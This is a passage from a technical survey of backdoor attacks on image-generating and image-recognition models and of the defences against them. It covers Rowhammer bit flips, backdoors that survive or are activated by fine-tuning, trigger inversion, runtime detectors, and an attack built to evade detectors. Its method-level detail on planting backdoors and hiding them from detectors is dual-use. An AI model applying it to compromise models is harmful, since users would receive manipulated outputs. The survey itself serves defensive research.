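A device copies a model into memory before running it. The usual kind of memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. If a program repeatedly opens the same row of memory cells, the electrical disturbance makes neighbouring rows leak faster. When too much charge escapes before the next refresh, a bit can change from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to.

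One changed bit can have a large effect. In an 8-bit model, the weight's stored value is

$$-128\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i$$

where each $b$ is a bit. The number 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the last bit turns it into 2, while flipping the first turns it into −125. If each unit stands for 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25.

An attacker can't choose freely among these bits, because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore mapped the weak cells first. They divided the model into 4-kilobyte pages and estimated how much each possible flip would strengthen the backdoor. For each promising page, they simulated placing it in up to 20 memory locations, including any unwanted flips, and chose the location that helped the attack most without ruining accuracy. They then got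 the operating system to put the pages in those locations and used Rowhammer to flip the bits.

The attacker in this scenario has an ordinary account on the victim's machine, knows the model and has already mapped the memory. Roy and colleagues used a desktop computer with an Intel i7-8700 processor and three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, two small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoors worked about 90% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%.

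The flipped bits account for only part of that success. The researchers had designed the trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, to fool the classifier. Without any flips, it worked 62% of the time on the 8-bit version of ResNet-20 and 49% of the time on the 32-bit version. On the memory module used for this comparison, the flips raised those rates to 95% and 90%.

Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, extended the attack to a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor, an arrangement that phones also use. They used the same type of Intel processor and tested three classifiers on CIFAR-10:

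| Model | Bits per weight | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32 | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

BridgeHammer builds its backdoors the same way ROBBIN does, so the trigger alone probably explains part of these success rates too. The loss of accuracy is sometimes large enough for an operator to notice, especially for ResNet-50 at 32 bits.

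The attack also assumes that the attacker can read the model file, follow the victim program's progress and pause the program twice. Android normally runs each app under a separate user identity and gives it private storage. An ordinary malicious app would therefore have to break through those protections before it could pause another app or read its private model file.

Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory, so the backdoor disappears when the program reloads the model. An investigator who later examined the stored file would find it unchanged. The attack best suits services that keep a model loaded for a long time, whereas a phone app may load one to make a few pictures and then free the memory.

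Wang and colleagues found that checking the weights in memory just before the model runs can detect the changes. The check calculates a short fingerprint of the weights and compares it with the original model's. It took 206 milliseconds for 24.3 megabytes of weights. Checking the whole iPhone version of DreamLite at that speed would take about 20 seconds, although a phone with dedicated hardware for such calculations could be much faster. The researchers ran the check once, so it would miss bits that an attacker flipped afterwards.

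Roy and colleagues suggest keeping model weights out of vulnerable memory. This removed the effect of the flips on ResNet-20, but between 7% and 61% of the memory pages in their three modules were vulnerable. A phone that avoided all such pages could have too little memory left for an image generator.

No one appears to have published a Rowhammer backdoor on a diffusion model, and neither ROBBIN nor BridgeHammer used a phone. But researchers have studied Rowhammer on phones for other purposes, so phone memory is not automatically safe. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) cites one such study, *Drammer*. Wang and colleagues plan to test Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and other edge devices.

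Designing the attack for a diffusion model would take longer because the attacker has to test many sets of flips. ROBBIN needed up to 46 pages to reach 90% success on ResNet-20. With up to 20 options for each page, that is about 900 tests. If each test required generating 100 images at one per second, the search would take about 26 hours. An attacker could run it on a server beforehand, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than controlling where the weights are stored in the victim's memory.

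## Does further training remove a backdoor, and can a device afford it?

People who suspect that a model has a backdoor are often advised to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of clean data. Fine-tuning removes some backdoors but leaves others almost untouched. It also takes far more memory than generating pictures.

### Why clean data can miss a backdoor

Consider one layer of a network, a grid of weights $W$ that multiplies an input $c$, such as an encoded caption. If $e$ is the error in the layer's output, a training step changes the weights by

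$$\Delta W = -\eta\, e\, c^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If $u$ is the encoded trigger, the same step changes the layer's response to the trigger by

$$\Delta W u = -\eta\, e\,(c \cdot u)$$

The product $c \cdot u$ measures how much the caption and the trigger overlap. If they don't overlap, the product is zero and the response to the trigger stays the same. The error $e$ is usually small too, because a backdoored model already handles clean captions correctly. A real network has many layers, so training can still change the response to the trigger indirectly, but clean examples do little to change the backdoor directly.

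*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* tests whether further training removes a backdoor. The researchers spent 4,000 training steps teaching Stable Diffusion 1.4 to put a landscape picture in the corner of its output when the prompt began with an invisible character. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary pictures and captions for 10,000 steps, and the landscape still appeared, with an average squared error of only 0.068. The backdoor quickly disappeared when they fine-tuned on ordinary pictures with the invisible character added to the start of some captions. Adding it at random positions worked more slowly.

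A defender who knows the trigger can therefore use ordinary training against it. *Sealing The Backdoor* reports that training on the original pictures, paired with captions containing the trigger, removed a similar patch from 97% of test pictures and a black-and-white style from 81%. But few defenders both know the trigger and have the original pictures.

Backdoors in the starting noise can also survive further training. In *Elijah* (2023), fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data left BadDiffusion's success rate close to 100%. A method aimed at the trigger itself cut that rate to zero within five passes through the data. Model owners also rely on this persistence to identify their models. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) describes training a model to produce a chosen picture in response to a secret prompt. The picture still appeared, somewhat distorted, after the researchers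 personalised the model with new photographs.

### Hundreds of backdoors in one model

Popular checkpoints often pass between several people, each of whom may train them further. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when eight attackers plant backdoors in the same model one after another. Each backdoor combines a trigger with an ordinary word. In one example, "sunglass" normally produces sunglasses, but produces a sandwich when the trigger comes before it.

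Backdoors planted this way can interfere with each other and spoil ordinary pictures. The researchers' attack, Hydra, reduces the interference by choosing its triggers carefully. It starts with random rare words from LAION captions and gives each word $t$ a score:

$$s(t) = \lambda_1 A(t) - \lambda_2 D(t) - \lambda_3 C(t) - \lambda_4 I(t)$$

$A$ measures how close the trigger brings a prompt's encoding to the target's, and $D$ measures how far it moves the encoding from the original. $C$ measures how tightly the encodings of different triggered prompts cluster, and $I$ measures how much the trigger disturbs prompts that belong to other backdoors. The $\lambda$ values set the balance between these terms. The search keeps the best words, recombines and alters their letters, replaces each result with the nearest word on the list, and repeats.

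Hydra then trains the text encoder together with a temporary classifier that predicts which backdoor, if any, a prompt contains, so that the encoder learns a distinct encoding for each backdoor. Another loss term moves those encodings towards pictures of the targets. Finally, Hydra trains the encoder and denoiser together on clean examples, on triggered prompts paired with target pictures, and on unrelated prompts that contain a trigger but keep their ordinary pictures. This last group trains the model to ignore a trigger unless the right word accompanies it.

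In a test of Hydra on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight attackers and 500 word pairs, human judges found the target in 97.5% of triggered pictures. FID was 20.1, compared with 18.7 for a clean model. Hydra also did much better than five other attacks, but that comparison is less reliable. It lists identical results for EvilEdit on three different datasets, which is very unlikely for separate measurements, and a score of 0% for VillanDiffusion, although other studies report more than 90%.

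Further training weakened Hydra but did not remove it quickly. After five other attacks on the same model, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%. Fine-tuning on clean data also reduced the rate gradually. Ordinary prompts kept producing the right pictures, so an owner could not tell from normal use whether the backdoor was gone. Fine-tuning all the weights weakened the backdoor more than training a LoRA adapter did, especially in the later stages. Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no learning rate, so the results are hard to compare with other tests.

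The structure of an adapter helps explain the difference. Training changes only its two small grids, $B$ and $A$, so the layer's response to the trigger becomes

$$(W + BA)u = Wu + BAu$$

The adapter can remove the backdoor only if $BAu$ cancels the harmful part of $Wu$, and clean data provide no training signal for this. Even if training did produce that cancellation, unloading the adapter would restore the whole backdoor.

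Some backdoors hardly weaken after full fine-tuning or adapter training on clean data. The one in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which responds to a prompt's meaning, still worked more than 90% of the time after either method.

### When fine-tuning works

By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that fine-tuning removes backdoors effectively and keeps the model useful, but its experiments did not include diffusion models. Differences in learning rate, amount of training and data can explain much of the disagreement.

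*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean training removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Training then ends at the same point wherever it starts, and a high initial learning rate gets it there sooner. The proof does not apply to image generators because they are neural networks, whose loss has many low points, some of which keep the backdoor.

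A higher learning rate can still help remove a backdoor. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) tested this with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Further training at a rate of 0.005 preserved accuracy but left ordinary backdoors working, while a rate of 0.01 removed them and reduced accuracy somewhat. The paper also tested backdoors designed to resist such training, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, most of these still worked at least 60% of the time afterwards.

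Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, looked at why ordinary fine-tuning stops too early. They fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on all the clean data available, then kept moving the weights in the same direction:

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + t(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the backdoored model and $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned one. Most of the four backdoors tested still worked in the fine-tuned model, at $t=1$. As $t$ increased from 1 to 2, moving the weights further in the same direction, the success rates fell substantially, with little harm to performance on clean pictures. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped once the clean loss was low. The paper's defence therefore rewards distance from the backdoored weights, as long as the clean loss stays below a limit.

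The kind of network matters too. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attack changes only a classifier's fully connected layers. The researchers retrained those layers for 20 passes through a few hundred clean pictures, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after retraining.

| Test pictures | Simple convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
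|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | stayed above 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | stayed above 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | fell to 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| German traffic signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the simple network's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the clean model's 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. An owner could easily mistake the higher accuracy for a successful repair.

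Results for diffusion models are also mixed. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained only the text encoder. VillanDiffusion's success rate fell from 99.5% to 71% after 500 steps, and BadT2I's fell from 65.5% to 12% after just 100. BadT2I had survived 10,000 steps in the earlier test, but that test used a corner patch, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a backdoor that produces a chosen object.

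They also retrained a different part of the model from the one BadT2I attacks. BadT2I's backdoor is in the denoiser, which learned to respond to one encoding of the trigger. Retraining the text encoder changes that encoding, so the denoiser may no longer respond to the trigger. If this explanation is right, the backdoor is still in the denoiser, and restoring the original text encoder could make it work again.

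### Clean training can activate a backdoor

In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into image-recognition encoders that stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean pictures. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on data similar to what the victim is likely to use. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that the original encoder ignores but that pushes all the copies towards the target class. After using this pattern to train the backdoor, the attacker trains the encoder to suppress its response to the pattern. The victim's fine-tuning weakens this suppression but leaves the backdoor in place.

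One test used microscope images of tissue, and the attacker's target answer was "no tumor". The victim trained the model on clean images from three hospitals. On images from another hospital, the trigger changed the model's answer from correct to "no tumor" for 72% of the images that showed a tumour. The attacker must guess the victim's task well, and there appears to be no published test of the attack on a diffusion model. Still, the result gives anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded medical model a reason to test it again afterwards.

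### How much memory does training take?

Running a model at 16 bits takes two bytes of memory per weight. Ordinary mixed-precision training, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, takes about 16 bytes per weight. It stores the weight (two bytes), its gradient (two) and a more precise copy of the weight (four). Adam, the usual optimiser, also keeps running averages of the weight's recent gradients (four) and of their squares (four).

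Adapter training needs much less memory, because only the adapter's weights take 16 bytes each. The table assumes an adapter with 1.6% as many weights as the denoiser, as in the LoRA example near the start.

| Denoiser weights | Running at 16 bits | Training an adapter | Training every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 GB | 0.9 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 1.6 billion | 3.2 GB | 3.6 GB | 25.6 GB |
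| 2 billion | 4 GB | 4.5 GB | 32 GB |

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to calculate gradients. They also leave out the text encoder, although a device could encode the captions first and then unload it. The 16-byte rule is approximate. Hu and colleagues report that training their 0.4-billion-weight model takes 6.6 gigabytes of memory, close to the estimate, but the 1.6-billion-weight version takes 18.8 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per weight.

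High-end phones typically have 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, which the operating system and other apps share. The Galaxy S25 in the video experiment described earlier had less than 11 gigabytes available. Full training of a 0.4-billion-weight denoiser might just fit on such a phone, if the activations were small enough. A denoiser the size of NanoFLUX's would need about three times the memory available.

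Time is another obstacle. Each training example requires a forward pass through the denoiser and a backward pass to calculate gradients, which together take about as long as three denoiser steps. The small SnapGen++ takes 0.36 seconds per step on an iPhone 16 Pro Max, so each example would take about 1.1 seconds. Training for 10,000 steps with 16 pictures per step would take two days of continuous running, or about eight days on a Galaxy S23. Both estimates are optimistic, because phones slow down when they get hot and their neural processors are designed mainly for running models, not training them. That much training also failed to remove BadT2I's patch backdoor.

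Quantization can undo a repair as well. Suppose fine-tuning moves each weight by 0.001 and the 4-bit version rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. Only about one weight in 100 would round to a different value, so the quantized model could be almost the same as it was before fine-tuning. An 8-bit version would keep more of the changes.

### Who can retrain the model?

The model's maker is in the best position to remove a backdoor because it has servers, training data and usually earlier checkpoints. If the backdoor came from a teacher model or a borrowed text encoder, the maker has to replace that part first.

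A phone manufacturer or app developer also has access to servers but may have received only the finished weights. Fine-tuning a four-step model with the ordinary diffusion loss could degrade its ability to work in so few steps. The company might then have to repeat the distillation too, and switching to another model may be cheaper.

Most phone owners can't realistically retrain a generator, because they would need an editable copy of the weights, suitable pictures with captions, and days of computing time. Some phones can train an adapter, but that would leave the backdoored weights in place. Owners can still remove a suspect adapter or stop using the app.

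A repaired model helps only the devices that can receive it. An app that downloads its model separately, as JuZhou's does, can fetch a new file even if the phone no longer gets system updates, as long as the developer still supports that phone. A model built into the system software stays as it is once the manufacturer stops sending updates. The phone's owner can switch to another app, but the owner of an unsupported home camera or portable scanner may have no way to install a different model. In that case, turning off the generative feature is safer.

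## How well can backdoors be found and removed?

A developer with a server can find most published noise triggers and remove the backdoors behind them in about an hour. Backdoors triggered by prompts are harder to find, because nobody can try every phrase. Several detectors instead look for unusual behaviour while the model makes a picture, but they raise too many false alarms for everyday use on a phone.

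### Searching for a noise trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from a suspect model. The defender adds a random pattern $r$ to many samples of ordinary noise, runs the model, and scores how strongly the results suggest a backdoor. They then adjust $r$ to raise the score and repeat. A pattern with a very high score is evidence of a backdoor, and the defender can use it in place of the real trigger when repairing the model.

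Elijah bases its score on the denoiser's first prediction. With ordinary starting noise, these predictions average out to roughly zero over many runs. BadDiffusion's loss adds about half of the trigger to the correct answer at the first step, so with triggered noise the predictions average about $r/2$. In simplified form, the search looks for a pattern that minimises

$$\left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\varepsilon_\theta(\varepsilon+r,\,T)\right]-\lambda r\,\right\rVert^2$$

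with $\lambda$ near 0.5. A clean model treats almost everything in its first input as noise, so its predictions should average about $r$, and an arbitrary pattern does not fit.

For deterministic samplers, VillanDiffusion doubles the trigger term, which brings the average up to $r$. A clean model should give nearly the same answer, so the first prediction no longer distinguishes clean models from backdoored ones. This may explain Elijah's poor results in *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Elijah recognised every BadDiffusion model, but on CIFAR-10 models that VillanDiffusion had attacked for deterministic samplers, it was right only 62% of the time. The triggers it recovered from those models worked in 9% of runs.

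TERD, published in 2024, recovers a backdoor's trigger and uses it to test both whole models and individual starting noises. In a comparison in *UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, TERD detected all the triggered noise from BadDiffusion and TrojDiff with no false alarms.

Diff-Cleanse examines finished pictures instead of the first prediction. For small images, it adds the same pattern to 100 samples of noise and generates 100 pictures. CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers $Z_i$, and the search adjusts $r$ to make the pictures more alike by minimising

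$$\ell = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(Z_i,Z_j) + \lambda\,\ell_e$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures. If at least half of them become nearly identical within 100 rounds, Diff-Cleanse classifies the model as backdoored.

The last term, $\ell_e$, penalises pictures with extremely low or high entropy, a measure of how varied their pixel values are. It is needed because some patterns make even a clean model produce only black pictures or static. Without it, detection accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%. But the penalty also steers the search away from a backdoor whose target is a plain black picture, which an attacker might want in a security camera.

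Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models and told them apart with 97% to 100% accuracy for each type of attack. The recovered triggers looked different from the originals but worked in 71% to 100% of runs. On a V100, a data-centre graphics card, each search of a CIFAR-10 model took two to eight minutes.

A phone could run this search in principle. For larger pictures, Diff-Cleanse uses batches of 20, so 100 rounds require 2,000 pictures, which would take a little over an hour at two seconds each. But a developer can run the search once on a server on behalf of all users. The result doesn't show whether a model responds to triggers in prompts.

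### Why the search can miss a change of variance

Diff-Cleanse always tests noise of the form $\varepsilon + r$. Ordinary noise has a mean square of 1, and adding a fixed pattern raises it, on average, to

$$1 + \overline{r^2}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean square of the pattern. The result can never fall below 1. The reduced-variance trigger in InvisibleDiffusion has a mean square of 0.5 and contains no repeated pattern, so no choice of $r$ can reproduce it.

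The defender could also vary the noise strength by testing $s\varepsilon + r$. With $r$ set to zero, trying ten values of $s$ with 100 pictures each would take only 1,000 pictures. A clean model might also produce unusually plain pictures from weak noise, so the defender should compare the results with a trusted model's. A target class, such as horses, would be harder to spot than one fixed picture because the outputs would vary. Jiang and colleagues did not test a trigger that changes only the variance.

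Detectors can also miss faint triggers, such as those in UIBDiffusion and *TooBad*, which evaded Elijah and TERD, as described earlier. Jiang and colleagues tried a different evasion, in which the attacker trains the model to have similar internal responses to clean and triggered noise. Diff-Cleanse still found those backdoors, but their triggers were large and visible, so the test doesn't show whether Diff-Cleanse would find faint ones.

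### Cutting out the channels that respond

The second stage of Diff-Cleanse removes channels, the parallel outputs with which each layer records different features of a picture. To estimate how much a channel matters, it multiplies each of the channel's weights $\theta_k$ by the gradient of the loss and adds the sizes of the results:

$$I = \sum_k \left|\,\theta_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\right|$$

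Diff-Cleanse scores each channel by multiplying its weights by their gradients. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 contributes 0.01 to the score, which is roughly how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Diff-Cleanse calculates the scores once for clean inputs and once for inputs with the recovered trigger, then removes the channels that score much higher for the triggered inputs.

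Removing 1% to 2% of the channels almost eliminated the backdoors. An older pruning method, which removes the channels that matter least to ordinary pictures, had to remove 7% to 13%. Setting trigger-sensitive weights to zero without removing whole channels worked badly, and in one case the attacker's picture then appeared even when the model started from ordinary noise.

The defender repairs the remaining damage by fine-tuning, and can use pictures generated by the suspect model as training data. The fine-tuning also trains the pruned model to match the original's predictions on clean inputs. Those inputs don't contain the noise trigger, so matching the predictions should not restore the backdoor. Fine-tuning took about 40 minutes, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the models from scratch. FID rose by about three to four points, a noticeable drop in quality for a good generator.

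Pruning removed the backdoor even when the recovered trigger activated it in only a small share of runs. The repair is therefore more useful than the detection figures alone suggest, provided that the search finds something related to the backdoor.

### Looking for jumps between denoising steps

For text-to-image models, *Backdoor Sentinel* compares the noise predictions from neighbouring steps. Normally they change smoothly. When a trigger pulls the unfinished picture towards the attacker's target, they can change suddenly. The detector measures the average squared difference:

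$$D_t = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\hat{\varepsilon}_t,\,\hat{\varepsilon}_{t-1}\right)$$

It first runs 500 clean prompts to find the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of this difference at each step. It then flags a new prompt if

$$D_t > \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$$

at any step it checks. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, at steps where predictions normally vary a lot, to 6, at steps where they are stable. An auditor can do this with a log of the predictions and does not need the weights, which a company may want to keep secret.

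The detector monitors the first 60% of the generation process, so an attacker might try to confine the backdoor to the rest. When the researchers trained BadT2I backdoors only for those last steps, the backdoors never worked. Backdoors trained for the earlier steps worked every time, and the detector was about 94% accurate on them. Training a model to avoid sudden changes made the backdoor harder to detect but severely damaged the pictures.

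The baseline has to match the app's settings. Detection became much less accurate when the 500 clean prompts used a different guidance strength from the user's prompt. An app that lets users adjust how closely the model follows the prompt would therefore need several baselines.

### Repairing a prompt backdoor

Most methods for unlearning a prompt backdoor require the defender to know the trigger. Examples from 2025 include *Sealing The Backdoor*, the distillation method described earlier, and SAU, which compares the attention patterns of prompts with and without the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* warns that removing the link between a trigger and a target can also damage the model's ability to draw what the trigger words normally mean. If "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, a crude repair may remove the zebra but leave the model unable to draw a beautiful dog.

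Its own repair needs one prompt that the detector has flagged, but not the exact trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions that contain the whole prompt unchanged, so the trigger must be somewhere in each. A trusted generator and the suspect model each make a picture for every version. The defender then trains the suspect model with

$$L = \left\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c)-\varepsilon \right\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\cos\!\left(\varepsilon_\theta(x^{\text{ref}}_t,t,c),\;\varepsilon_\theta(x^{\text{bad}}_t,t,c)\right)$$

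Here $x^{\text{ref}}_t$ and $x^{\text{bad}}_t$ are noisy versions of the trusted and suspect pictures, and $c$ is the prompt. The first term trains the model to reconstruct the trusted picture. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the path to the attacker's target. Training covers only the range of steps where the detector found sudden changes.

The table compares this repair with two older editing methods on the same four backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures are averages, and FID measures how much ordinary pictures differ from a clean model's.

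| Model | ASR | FID of ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 84.9% | 42.9 |
| ReFACT, edits the text encoder | 48.5% | 43.0 |
| UCE, edits cross-attention | 23.2% | 90.2 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 1.5% | 42.4 |

The repair took 50 training steps and about three minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. When the training was spread over all denoising steps, it took about 200 training steps to get a similar result against one of the backdoors. According to the abstract, the repair invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples, but some of those samples did not produce the target even before the repair, when EvilEdit's backdoor worked only 46.8% of the time.

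The trusted generator can be a different model from the one being repaired. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were also used to repair the larger SDXL, which reduced the attack's success rates from between 65% and 100% to between 0% and 5.5%. A developer who has no clean copy of a phone model could therefore try a different trusted generator. But each repair starts from a known bad prompt, so a model with hundreds of separate backdoors, like those Hydra plants, might need many repairs.

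Quantization could undo much of this repair, as it can with ordinary fine-tuning, because the 50 training steps move each weight by roughly 0.00025 at most, a quarter of the shift in the earlier example. The developer should therefore test the model again after quantization.

### Checking prompts during use

UFID makes small changes to an input and checks whether the generated pictures remain similar. For a prompt, it adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man". A prompt for a boat on a lake should produce varied pictures after these changes, but a strong backdoor may produce the attacker's picture every time. UFID compares all the pictures and flags the prompt if their average similarity is too high. It needs no access to the model's weights or internal values.

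For models without prompts, UFID adds extra noise to the starting noise at a weight of about 0.01. Guan and colleagues tested this with DDPM, which varies ordinary pictures anyway because it adds fresh noise at each step. With a deterministic sampler, such a small change should barely alter an ordinary picture. Clean inputs could then look as suspicious as triggered ones, so the test may need more added noise on a phone.

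T2IShield reads the cross-attention maps, which record which parts of the picture each word influences. In an ordinary prompt, "boat" and "lake" affect different areas. Some triggers make all the maps look alike. One version of T2IShield measures how far each word's map $M^i$ lies from the average map $\bar{M}$:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert M^i-\bar{M}\right\rVert$$

where $L$ is the number of words or word pieces. A low value suggests a trigger. The other version also compares how the maps vary together. T2IShield was designed for an older type of denoiser called a U-Net and does not work directly on the transformers in many newer generators.

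NaviT2I, which Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, presented at a 2025 computer vision conference, looks for one word with an unusually large effect inside the model. It runs the first denoising step on the full prompt, then repeats that step with each significant word blanked out in turn. For word $k$ it calculates

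$$V_k = \frac{\text{change in the denoiser's internal values}}{\text{change in the encoded prompt}}$$

It divides the largest $V_k$ by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter, and flags the prompt if the ratio is unusually high. Dividing by the change in the encoded prompt keeps an ordinary word from looking suspicious just because it changes the meaning a lot.

The method uses only the first step because the prompt has most of its influence early. When Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through a 50-step generation, the final picture matched the early prompt, even if the later prompt controlled more of the steps. They also proved, under idealised assumptions, that the effect of changing the prompt shrinks exponentially as the picture becomes less noisy.

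Short prompts are a problem for NaviT2I. Captions in the tests had about six significant words, but someone making a sticker might type only two, which leaves the method almost nothing to compare the trigger with.

### Which detector works best?

*Backdoor Sentinel* compares all four methods on the same five attacks. Each test used 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

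| Detector | BadT2I, invisible character | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | Personalised backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, distance from average map | 51.6% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 63.7% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| T2IShield, joint variation | 50.9% | 51.1% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| UFID | 50.9% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
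| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 86.1% |

T2IShield and UFID detect backdoors best when the trigger replaces the whole image, as in VillanDiffusion, but do little better than guessing when the trigger changes only a corner or one object.

NaviT2I's reported accuracy differs between studies. Zhai and colleagues report an average of 89.3% over eight attacks. For a personalised backdoor, they report 95.6%, compared with 52.7% in the table, but the two tests used different personalisation methods. *Backdoor Sentinel* attributes the low result to a backdoor that acts after the generation steps NaviT2I checks.

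The figures for EvilEdit and the personalised backdoor may overstate how well the detector in *Backdoor Sentinel* works. For EvilEdit, every triggered prompt contained "beautiful dog" and none of the clean prompts mentioned a dog, so a detector that reacted to dogs would also have scored well. A fairer test would include ordinary dog prompts among the clean ones.

Accuracy also falls on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, *Backdoor Sentinel* was 77% and 85% accurate for the two BadT2I triggers, and NaviT2I did no better than guessing. But Zhai and colleagues found NaviT2I was 89% and 74% accurate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against two Rickrolling attacks. Those attacks change the text encoder, which may make them easier for NaviT2I to detect.

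Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, built a benchmark that runs nine attacks and four defences under common rules. The defences are Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and changes to the prompt's wording. Their attack results help explain why some backdoors are easier to detect. They made "dog" produce a cat, then asked GPT-4o whether the cat appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt survived:

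| Attack | Target appeared | Other details preserved |
|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Personalisation, learned word | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% |

The most reliable attack here also replaced nearly everything else in the picture. EvilEdit was less reliable but left most details unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that its attention maps stayed distinct for each word, so T2IShield had little to detect.

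The benchmark also shows how much an attack success rate depends on the judge. An image classifier found EvilEdit's cat in 37.1% of pictures, while GPT-4o found it in 61.1%. Two repairs can be compared fairly only if the same judge is used for both.

### A backdoor designed to escape detection

Zhang and colleagues built an attack called Trigger without Trace to defeat T2IShield and UFID. Its trigger is a sentence structure instead of a particular word, as in "His dog in the yard barked at the man". This fixed order of articles, nouns, prepositions and a verb is rare in real image prompts, so users would seldom enter it by accident.

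GPT-4o wrote 1,100 prompts with this structure, and 900 were used for training. The researchers then swapped, added or deleted words to make clean examples and trained the text encoder to treat these normally. This defeats UFID, because adding a phrase switches the backdoor off and the pictures vary again. Another term in the loss makes the attention maps for triggered prompts statistically similar to those for clean prompts. The first version of T2IShield caught nearly every triggered prompt without that term and almost none with it.

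The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two versions of T2IShield caught 3% and 0.5% of the triggered prompts, and UFID caught 0.75%. The FID of ordinary pictures rose from 19.1 to 20.8.

Zhang and colleagues also list detection rates for the original Stable Diffusion of 9.6% and 6.3% for T2IShield's two detectors and 15.4% for UFID. These appear to be false-alarm rates. If so, all three detectors were less likely to flag a prompt with this trigger than an ordinary prompt on a clean model.

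The attack might also evade NaviT2I. Blanking out any of several words breaks the sentence structure that acts as the trigger, so no single word has to stand out. Zhai and colleagues tried a related trigger, Biblical style, but their backdoor succeeded only 28.5% of the time and activated by accident on 16.3% of clean prompts. They trained it into the denoiser, while Zhang and colleagues used the text encoder, which seems better suited to learning grammar. No one appears to have published a test of the sentence-structure attack against NaviT2I or *Backdoor Sentinel*.

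The backdoor's sensitivity to wording is also its main weakness. In the researchers' examples, swapping, adding or deleting words restored the normal picture. An app that rewrites each poem as a list of keywords, as JuZhou's does, would probably destroy the trigger. Zhang and colleagues consider changing prompts impractical because such changes greatly reduce the quality of ordinary pictures, whereas *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* reports only a small loss. The kind of change probably matters, since misspelling a word harms a picture more than adding a neutral phrase does.

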